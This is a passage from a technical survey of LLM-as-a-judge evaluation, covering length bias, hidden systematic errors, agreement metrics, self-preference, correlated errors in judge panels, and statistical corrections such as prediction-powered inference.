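Length preference can also cause ranking errors, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues showed with short overviews of the Moon. Each overview has six statements drawn from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Each set contains 30 overviews, five of them entirely true. The researchers elaborated about half of the overviews, and whether an overview was elaborated had almost no relation to its quality. Fifteen judges each compared every pair in both orders to pick the "more accurate and complete" answer.

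The researchers described the verdicts with the same kind of formula used for position bias, adding a term for elaboration:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = quality gap + *c* × elaboration gap + *b*

As before, *p* is the probability of picking the first answer and *b* is the position bias. The elaboration gap is 1 if only the first answer is elaborated, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. A positive *c* means that the judge favours elaboration. The last two columns show how many of the five entirely true overviews reached the top five, without and with the elaboration term:

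| Judge | *c* | Found without the term | Found with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

The weaker judges put elaborated overviews containing false statements in the top five in place of true ones. Judging in both orders and taking the majority didn't help the five most biased judges, whose average stayed at 61%. Seven stronger judges found all five true overviews without correction, though each judged only one to three sets.

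The correction appears to measure the bias and subtract it, but Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that the verdicts can't determine *c*. Suppose an elaborated overview beats a terse one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a total of 1 in the formula if there is no position bias. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Quality gap | *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the elaborated overview is better) | 0 | 1 |
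| 0 (they are equally good) | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (the elaborated overview is worse) | 2 | 1 |

Comparisons with other overviews don't help determine *c*, because the formula predicts the same verdicts if the quality of every elaborated overview goes up and *c* goes down by the same amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, and every value of *c* they tried still fitted equally well. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same answer can appear in both positions.

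The value of *c* in the first table therefore depends on an assumption built into the model, that elaborated answers are on average no better than terse ones. The Moon overviews were designed to meet this assumption, but in SummEval, a set of summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tend to be better. The same kind of correction there reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. Even where the assumption holds, *c* is better for comparing judges than as an absolute measure. GPT-4o-mini's *c* of 0.98 implies that it would choose an elaborated answer over an equally good terse one 73% of the time, but in the direct test it did so every time.

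One solution is to write the same content in a terse and an elaborated version and require the model to assign both the same quality. A comparison between the two versions then depends only on *c* and *b*, which can be separated by showing the versions in both orders. In all 24 sets built this way, the verdicts determined *c*. This method is good for auditing a judge but less practical for comparing existing answers, since someone has to rewrite them without changing their content.

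The other solution is to use some comparisons with known answers and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more such comparisons, the correction never passed this check in the 60 sets where length was a real sign of quality, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Even with 40 known comparisons, however, the correction passed in only 59% of cases where length was misleading.

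Xu, Zeng and colleagues also report a less convincing success on LLMBar. In the pairs where the wrong answer responds to a similar but different instruction, the longer answer is right only 13% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini chose it 40% of the time. A correction for length and format, trained on the known labels, raised agreement with those labels from 58% to 86%. However, always choosing the shorter answer would score about 87%, so the correction may do little more than apply that rule. The 40% also doesn't prove a preference for length, because choosing at random would pick the longer answer 50% of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini was right on about 60% of pairs where the shorter answer was right and about 42% where the longer one was. By the accuracy-difference measure, it leaned slightly towards short answers, though the longer answer was right in only about 17 pairs.

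### Length-controlled scores

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known correction for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports the share of comparisons that the model wins. The length-controlled version fits a formula that predicts the verdicts from the difference between the two models, the difference in length between their answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length difference to zero and calculates how often the model would have won.

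Controlling for length made the benchmark harder to game. When the researchers told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its raw score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled score ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's model rankings and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Each model in AlpacaEval answers many instructions at different lengths, so the data can determine the length term, unlike *c* for the Moon overviews. But the method removes the effect of length even if a model's longer answers win because they contain more correct information, and the model then loses credit for that information. The comparison with Chatbot Arena can't rule this out, because Arena votes don't measure correctness. The method also adjusts only a model's overall score, not the individual verdicts, so it can't stop a judge from rewarding a long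 wrong answer during training.

Another option is to equalise the answers' lengths before the judge sees them. Zarei and colleagues set each summary's target length at 10% of the article's. A program counted the words and sent each draft back to the model until it was within a tenth of the target. The longer summary had won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and this fell to 57%. The correlation between length and verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16. Some of the remaining preference may be justified, since even a few extra words can add a fact. Equalising lengths suits summaries better than mathematical solutions, where a strict word limit could force a model to leave out necessary steps.

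## How a high average score can hide systematic errors

A judge's accuracy is an average over right and wrong answers, easy and hard questions, and all the models that wrote the answers. If most of the judge's errors fall in one small group, the average can stay high even when its verdicts on that group are almost useless.

### When most answers are right

A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would be at the edge of the ranges that Jain and colleagues found for most judges of programming feedback. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, this judge accepts 864 of the right ones and rejects 25 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 88.9%. If only 500 are right, it accepts 480 of the right ones and rejects 125 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 60.5%. In both cases it accepts three out of four wrong answers.

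The scores that this judge gives to models are also misleading. With θ for a model's true score, *q*₁ for the sensitivity and *q*₀ for the specificity, Lee and colleagues write the expected reported score as a straight line:

(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀)

A perfect judge has a slope of 1 and starts at zero. The judge in the example has a slope of 0.21 and starts at 75%, the score it would give a model that gets everything wrong. It gives 87.6% to a model that is right 60% of the time and 91.8% to one that is right 80% of the time, which shrinks a 20-point lead to 4.2 points.

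Statisticians call the slope Youden's J. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should choose judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and ranks judges in the same order. The table compares the example judge with one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The last column shows roughly how many answers each model must give before the expected gap between the two models exceeds its 95% margin of error.

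| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy when 90% of answers are right | J | Reported scores for models at 60% and 80% | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with rates of 96% and 25% | 88.9% | 0.21 | 87.6% and 91.8% | 400 |
| Judge with rates of 80% and 80% | 80.0% | 0.60 | 56.0% and 68.0% | 125 |
| Known answers | 100% | 1 | 60.0% and 80.0% | 40 |

Anyone who chose between the judges by their accuracy on mostly right answers would pick the one that is worse at telling models apart.

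Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the work of clinical AI agents and asked judges to find them. If 5% of cases were faulty, 63% of the best judge's warnings would be real, but if 1% were faulty, only 25% would be. Both figures imply that this judge is about 33 times as likely to flag a faulty case as a sound one. But at 1%, there are 99 sound cases for every faulty one, so false alarms would outnumber real warnings by three to one.

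### When most items are easy

Easy questions can hide errors in the same way. Suppose a test has 900 easy items, on which a judge is 99% accurate, and 100 hard ones, on which it is 60% accurate. The judge's overall accuracy is 95.1%. If it flipped a coin on every hard item, it would still score 94.1%.

A good score on easy questions may also be weak evidence of how well a judge catches mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models mark one another's answers to 4,444 questions without the answer key. The judges recognised right answers more reliably on easier questions, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

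The clearest recent example is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), which tested ten judges on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The exam is a collection of very hard questions on many subjects, and each judge was given the correct answers. Each judge used three prompts, from a bare instruction to a long list of rules and examples, at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 designs and 36,000 verdicts. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst design reached 92.7%.

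The errors were far from evenly spread:

| Items | Number | Accuracy | Errors | Errors that accept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 designs agreed | 429 | 100% | 0 | – |
| At least 90% agreed | 124 | 96.5% | 263 | 29.3% |
| Fewer agreed ("ambiguous") | 47 | 64.4% | 1,004 | 78.2% |
| All | 600 | 96.5% | 1,267 | 68.0% |

The ambiguous items are 8% of the set and account for 79% of the errors.

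The overall figure is also high partly because of how Vaugrante and Hagendorff labeled the items. They treated the majority verdict as correct when at least 90% of the designs agreed, and labeled only the 47 ambiguous items by hand. If all 60 designs made the same mistake on an item, all 60 verdicts counted as correct. Under this rule, the average accuracy couldn't have fallen below 90.1%, even if every verdict on the ambiguous items had been wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that basing labels on the judges' consensus weakens their accuracy findings.

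Judges with similar overall scores made different kinds of error:

| Judge | Accuracy, all items | Accuracy, ambiguous items | Errors that accept a wrong answer, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.9% | 81.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 63.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 72.5% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 59.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 33.7% | 97.2% |

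DeepSeek and Claude each made about 130 errors in 3,600 verdicts. DeepSeek's errors nearly cancel out, so using it as the judge would make Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only about 0.4 points too low. Using Claude would make that score about 2 points too high, and using Gemini 3.7 Flash would make it almost 6 points too high.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of a judge's errors that accept a wrong answer, which depends on how many of the answers are wrong. In two passes over the 47 ambiguous answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly accepted an answer 64 times, so at least 32 must be wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly rejected an answer 15 times in two passes, so at least 8 must be right. If a judge guessed at random, 68% to 83% of its errors would therefore be lenient. The judges' average of 78.2% falls inside that range, so it is weak evidence that they lean towards leniency, though Gemini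 3.7 Flash's 96.8% is well above the range. A program that rejected every ambiguous answer would be right at least 68% of the time, more often than the average judge.

The longest prompt lowered the share of errors that were lenient from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%. Errors dropped from 359 to 316 on the ambiguous items but rose from 47 to 159 on the items where nearly all designs agreed. This may be partly because the judge must, under this prompt, reject an answer whose reasoning contains a critical error, even if the result looks plausible. Some of the added errors could be correct verdicts under that stricter rule. Lowering the reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency. Switching the model had the largest effect. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all items and 36.5% of the ambiguous ones.

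The study also had judges rate the sentiment of 501 sentences from 1 to 7, with the average of ten people's ratings as the standard. When the errors are averaged, ratings that are too high can cancel ratings that are too low. TextBlob, a simple rule-based program, had an average error of 0.02 points, compared with 0.07 for the judge models. But its typical error on a single sentence was 1.46 points, compared with 0.37 for the judge models.

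### What Cohen's kappa corrects

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy for agreement that looks high only because one label is common:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its overall rate of each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. The earlier judge, which accepts 96% of right answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones, would accept 939 of 1,000 answers if 900 were right. By chance, the judge and the answer key would both mark an answer correct 0.9 × 0.939 = 84.5% of the time, and both mark it incorrect 0.1 × 0.061 = 0.6% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 85.1% and observed agreement is 88.9%, so kappa is 0.25.

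If half of the answers are right, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.21. The two kappas are close, although the accuracies are 28 points apart. But kappa also depends on the base rate. If 99% of the answers are right, the same judge is 95.3% accurate and its kappa is 0.08.

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for their 21 judges and called the difference "kappa deflation":

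| Test set | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

The paper attributes the gap on MT-Bench between 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 to chance agreement of about one third, since each pair has three possible labels (first, second or tie). The arithmetic doesn't support this, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.775.

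This is probably because the two figures cover different pairs. Raw agreement excludes pairs that the human graders called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement on all pairs, compared with 85% on pairs with a human winner. About half of Gemini's 34-point gap would then come from ties and half from the correction for chance. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar drop in agreement for GPT-4, from 85% to 66%, when they counted ties and verdicts that changed with presentation order.

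JudgeBench and RewardBench have only two labels, each correct about half the time, so kappa is roughly twice the accuracy minus one and adds no information beyond accuracy. The gap between accuracy and kappa equals the judge's error rate, apart from the effect of missing verdicts. For example, GPT-5.4 is wrong on 6.0% of RewardBench pairs, and its kappa is 6.2 points below its accuracy.

### How judges change rank

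Kappa also can't show whether a judge that is good on one test will be good on another. Norman and colleagues ranked the judges by kappa on each test set:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 6 | 3 |
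| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Llama falls 15 places, the largest drop between any two sets. Someone who chose it because it agreed with human voters would have one of the two worst judges of correctness in the group.

Some of the movement in rank is noise. On MT-Bench, the judges in 8th and 17th place have kappas of 0.451 and 0.430, each with a margin of error of about 0.03. MiniMax's rise therefore reflects the small differences between judges on MT-Bench more than a change in MiniMax. GPT-4o fell partly because it wrote the JudgeBench answers, which puts it at a disadvantage when judging them.

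### When errors depend on the author

The straight-line formula assumes the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model it marks. If that holds and the slope is positive, the more accurate model gets the higher expected score. Chance can change the order of models with similar accuracy in a small sample, but more data will correct this.

If the error rates depend on who wrote the answer, each model has its own line and more data doesn't help. Suppose that model A is right 80% of the time and model B 75%, and that the judge accepts 98% of the right answers from both. The table compares two judges that make the same total number of errors:

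| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted by an even-handed judge | 19% | 19% |
| Reported score | 82.2% | 78.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted by a judge that favours B | 5% | 30% |
| Reported score | 79.4% | 81.0% |

Both judges are 94.2% accurate, but the second puts the weaker model first.

Unequal rates of this kind do occur on items with known answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins measured them in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Twelve models wrote programs for 177 LiveCodeBench problems, and the same models then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Running the tests gave the true results. The researchers divided the share of its own failures that a judge passed by the average share it passed for models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference:

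| Judge | Accuracy | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 16.6 to 24.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 6.0 | 4.9 to 7.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but also the most uneven. Its pass rate for its own failures could be 20 times its rate for failures by unrelated models only because the latter was below 5%. With a rate that low, even a moderate pass rate for its own failures is large by comparison.

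The ratio also overstates favouritism if GPT-5's failures are subtler than those of a weak model such as Gemma 3 4B. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio is not adjusted for difficulty. The interval is probably also too narrow, because it treats every test as separate evidence even though one bug can make a program fail many tests.

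On IFEval, where programs check whether an answer obeys instructions such as avoiding commas, the effect was much smaller. The ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and the researchers found only two of the twelve clearly above 1.

Pairwise judging shows a similar pattern. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), models compared their own answers with those of seven rivals. In competition mathematics pairs where only one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. These figures suggest that its own answer was right in well over 90% of the pairs with one right answer, so a judge that always chose its own answer would also have looked accurate.

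A judge can favour its own wrong answers without recognising its own writing. If it reaches the same wrong result again when judging, it will prefer any answer with that result, whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that writing out long reasoning before the verdict reduced this problem, but Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce it on IFEval.

The bias can extend to related models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied a simplified case in which the judge's own answers to multiple-choice questions serve as the key. Judges scored models weaker than themselves too high, especially models from the same company, and stronger models too low. This can reverse a ranking. In an extreme case, if the judge is right on 80% of questions, a perfect model scores 80%, while a model that copies all the judge's answers,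 including the mistakes, scores 100%.

A judge can be more lenient with some models than others and still rank them correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that judges reject fewer wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them, while sensitivity rises only slightly, which favours the model that is already ahead. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 60% and 80%, and a judge with 95% sensitivity has a specificity of 80% for the first and 50% for the second. It would score them at 65% and 86%. Both scores are too high, but the 21-point gap is close to the true gap of 20 points.

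Systematic errors are most likely to change a ranking when the models' scores are close. In Jain and colleagues' data, four of the six models with human labels had true scores between 92.8% and 93.5%. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would shrink that range to 0.15 points, so a tiny difference in how it treats two models could decide their order. Jain and colleagues note that a judge's ability to spot an invalid comment may depend on which model wrote it.

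*K-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on real scientific requests, and two of its three judges were also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge, but it scored its own work 0.83 points higher than predicted from its general strictness and the other judges' scores for that work. That is about twice the gap between first and second place in the published ranking. The requests have no answer key, so the excess could reflect a legitimate difference in judgment about quality rather than self-preference.

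Other studies found little or no self-preference. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, judges seemed to favour work by their own model family, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the type of fault. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found at most a small self-preference in judges of short answers to questions about a text. Its strictest test counts only cases where the model that wrote an answer accepts it and every other judge rejects it, so it misses any error that another judge also makes.

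### Breakdowns that expose the errors

Different breakdowns of the same verdicts bring out different problems:

| What to publish with the average | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity and the share of right answers | A judge that accepts nearly everything |
| The score of a program that always gives the commonest verdict | An accuracy that takes no skill to reach |
| Accuracy and error direction by difficulty | Failures on a small group of hard items |
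| Ties and missing verdicts, with every measure on the same items | Gaps that come from changing the denominator |
| Results on at least two kinds of test | A judge that matches preferences but misses mistakes |
| Both error rates for each author | Verdicts that favour particular models |

Questions should be grouped by difficulty independently of the judges' disagreements, because grouping by disagreement guarantees low scores on the "hard" group. Zhou and colleagues used the share of 15 models' attempts at each question that were correct. This measure also relies on models, but on their answers to the questions rather than their verdicts.

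For the last row, comparing a judge's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards others isn't enough, because its own wrong answers may be harder for everyone to catch. A version of *K-Bench*'s calculation, applied to wrong answers only, allows for that:

excess leniency = (share of its own wrong answers the judge accepts − share of others' it accepts) − (the same difference for the other judges)

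Suppose a judge accepts 40% of its own wrong answers and 10% of other models' wrong answers, a gap of 30 points. If other judges accept 30% and 10% of the same answers, their gap is 20 points, so the first judge's excess is 10 points. To find out whether this excess comes from favouritism or from the judge repeating the mistake it made when answering, a researcher could give it other models' answers that reach the same wrong result.

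These breakdowns need many more labels than an average does. Measuring a specificity of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 wrong answers from each author. If a model is right 90% of the time, finding that many wrong answers means labelling about 2,500.

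## What panels of judges and labelled samples can correct

A developer who suspects that a judge makes systematic errors can have several judges vote, or have people label a sample of the answers. Voting reduces errors that the judges make independently. Labelled answers can correct a model's overall score even when every judge makes the same mistakes, but they don't show which verdicts on the unlabelled answers are wrong.

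### When extra votes help

If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%, because most of the judges are rarely wrong on the same item. If they are all wrong on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, however many judges vote.

Yang and colleagues use a model that covers the cases in between. Each item has its own probability *q* that a vote on it will be right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, with an average equal to the judge's accuracy *p* and a spread that depends on the correlation between votes, ρ:

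*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), where *s* = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is near 0, *q* is about the same for every item and the votes are independent. When ρ is near 1, *q* is close to 0 or 1 for most items, so extra votes mostly repeat the first one. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the model gives:

| Correlation between votes | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
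| 0.5 | 80.0% | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.9 | 80.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

Yang and colleagues had single models vote several times on the LLMBar pairs, with enough randomness for the votes to differ. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

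Even that small rise may not come from voting. The judge is right less than half the time, so independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 44.5% with three votes and 43.1% with five. Also, the 46.3% is the judge's score in the main test, which used much less randomness, so the change of setting could explain the rise. All the single-model panels on LLMBar, taken together, provide better evidence. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points, while those from the correlated model were typically off by 0.8.

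### Different models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that models often share mistakes, which limits how much more independent the votes become when a panel uses different models. They compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen a wrong option at random. In a larger set of 349 models and questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

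Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce a panel's errors but make the remaining ones more alike. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which would produce agreement even between unrelated models without making their votes more useful.

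Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a mixed panel is worth. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

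effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% and the average judge 67.5%. On two similar test sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel therefore protects a developer from choosing a poor judge, but with enough labels to identify the best judge, the developer could do about as well or better using that judge alone. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or combining them with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one.

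All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Some of these answers may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on pairs from RewardBench, where the labels depend less on interpretation.

A judge built differently might be expected to fail on different items. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which write no reasoning. They took the 12 most confident errors of each model on each of seven test sets and looked at how three ordinary judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had marked the same items:

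| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Errors here were judged against human ratings, and many of them are debatable. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have missed unwritten conventions that the raters followed.

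Rao and Callison-Burch also tried keeping a decision model's confident verdicts and sending the other cases to one of the three ordinary judges. This raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence cut-off on the test data. The method is more useful for saving money, since on most of the test sets it matched the best ordinary judge for less than half the cost.

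### Letting a minority reject an answer

If judges are too lenient, a majority vote will be lenient too. Jain and colleagues therefore let a minority of their 14 judges of programming feedback reject a comment. A simple majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. When any four votes were enough to reject a comment, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Across the six models whose feedback had human labels, the largest error in a model's score fell from 4.8 points to 2.8.

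Missing verdicts also affected the veto less. The majority rule's largest error was 14.8 points before the researchers repaired badly formatted replies, while the repair barely changed the veto's results.

Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the number four, and they chose it on the same six models they used to test it. The accuracy of the panel's scores also depends on how many comments are valid. The panel still accepts 69% of invalid comments, but these errors and its rejections of valid comments cancel out when about 94% of comments are valid, which is close to the true figure for five of the six models. If only 60% were valid, the panel would report about 85%.

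No voting rule could have caught all the bad comments, because all 14 judges accepted 26% of them.

### Flagging doubtful verdicts without labels

Instead of changing the voting rule, a developer can try to find the verdicts that need a human check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, introduced a method called SCUR that does this without labels. It starts with the probability that each judge gives to each answer being better. Where possible, it repeats the question with the answers swapped or the instructions changed. A statistical model then predicts each judge's probability from those of the other judges, and SCUR looks for three signs of trouble:

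- The predicted preference is close to 50:50.
- The judges are uncertain, or their own probabilities don't match the predictions.
- Swapping the answers or changing the instructions shifts the preference.

SCUR ranks each sign against other items, as a percentile from 0 to 1, and combines the three percentiles into one risk score:

risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)(1 − *z*₃)]^(1/3)

The panel chose the wrong answer on one LLMBar item by three votes to two. The item had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a risk of 0.794.

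Ba and colleagues compared the panel's error rate on all items with its error rate on the half that SCUR ranked as less risky. The last column uses a simpler ranking, by how close the panel's average probability is to 50%:

| Test set | All verdicts | Less risky half, SCUR | Less risky half, average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
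| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |

The simple ranking provides much of the benefit, especially on HaluEval. On Chatbot Arena and LLMBar, the riskier half of the verdicts were wrong about half the time, so a developer would lose little by discarding them. The results in the last two rows are less certain because each trial had only 83 test items from LLMBar and 40 from LLMEval².

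Unanimous mistakes are the hardest to find. SCUR ranked errors better than the simpler methods when at least 80% of the judges agreed. It also flagged one Chatbot Arena item on which every judge disagreed with the human voter. It flagged that item because changing the conditions had an unusually large effect on the judges' preference. But if every judge confidently gives the same wrong verdict whatever the order or instructions, all three signs stay low. Ba and colleagues therefore warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

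### Correcting a score with known error rates

Labelled answers can reveal even the errors that all judges share. Lee and colleagues recommend solving the formula for a judge's reported score, *p*, to find the model's true score, θ. With *q*₁ for sensitivity and *q*₀ for specificity, as before:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The lenient judge from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, gave 87.6% to a model that was right 60% of the time. The correction recovers the true score:

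(0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60

In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rates from labelled answers, and dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the numerator by almost five. The corrected score would be 48% if the developer estimated the specificity at 20%, and 68% if the estimate were 30%.

Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the 95% margin of error is:

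1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that are truly wrong and truly right. Having the judge mark more answers shrinks only the first term. With 200 labelled answers from this model, the margin is about 21 points either way, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of others. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 3,400 labels. If people marked a random sample of the model's answers and ignored the judge, 370 labels would be enough.

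Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide after the half below zero is cut off. Their judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it reports a score of 30%. It would give the same score to a model that gets everything wrong, so the corrected score is zero. Even with half the interval cut off, their formula seems to require about 350 labels if half are for right answers and half for wrong ones. For a model with a true score of 50%, an interval 10 points wide would require about 640 labels with the same judge, compared with 384 for marking by hand.

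Lee and colleagues show that, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than hand marking with the same number of labels. When both are 90%, the corrected score is more precise for true scores between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

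Jain and colleagues fitted the same relation to all 14 judges and all 14 models at once. With human labels for five models, their estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids dividing by a small number. In prediction-powered inference, people mark a random sample of the model's answers, and the judge marks those and many more. The developer then adjusts the judge's score by its average error on the sample:

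estimate = judge's score on the large set + (true score − judge's score) on the labelled sample

For example, suppose the judge scores the model at 87.6% on 10,000 answers. On the labelled sample, the judge scores the model at 88% and people score it at 61%, so the judge is 27 points too high. The corrected estimate is 87.6 − 27 = 60.6%.

If the judge is poor, this adjustment can be less precise than using the human marks alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

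estimate = true score on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's score on the large set − judge's score on the labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ is small when the judge's verdicts say little about the true marks. The table compares margins of error for a model with a true score of 60%, using 200 labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts:

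| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Hand marking only | Correction formula | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% and 25% | 6.8 points | 20.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 80% and 80% | 6.8 points | 9.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 95% and 95% | 6.8 points | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |

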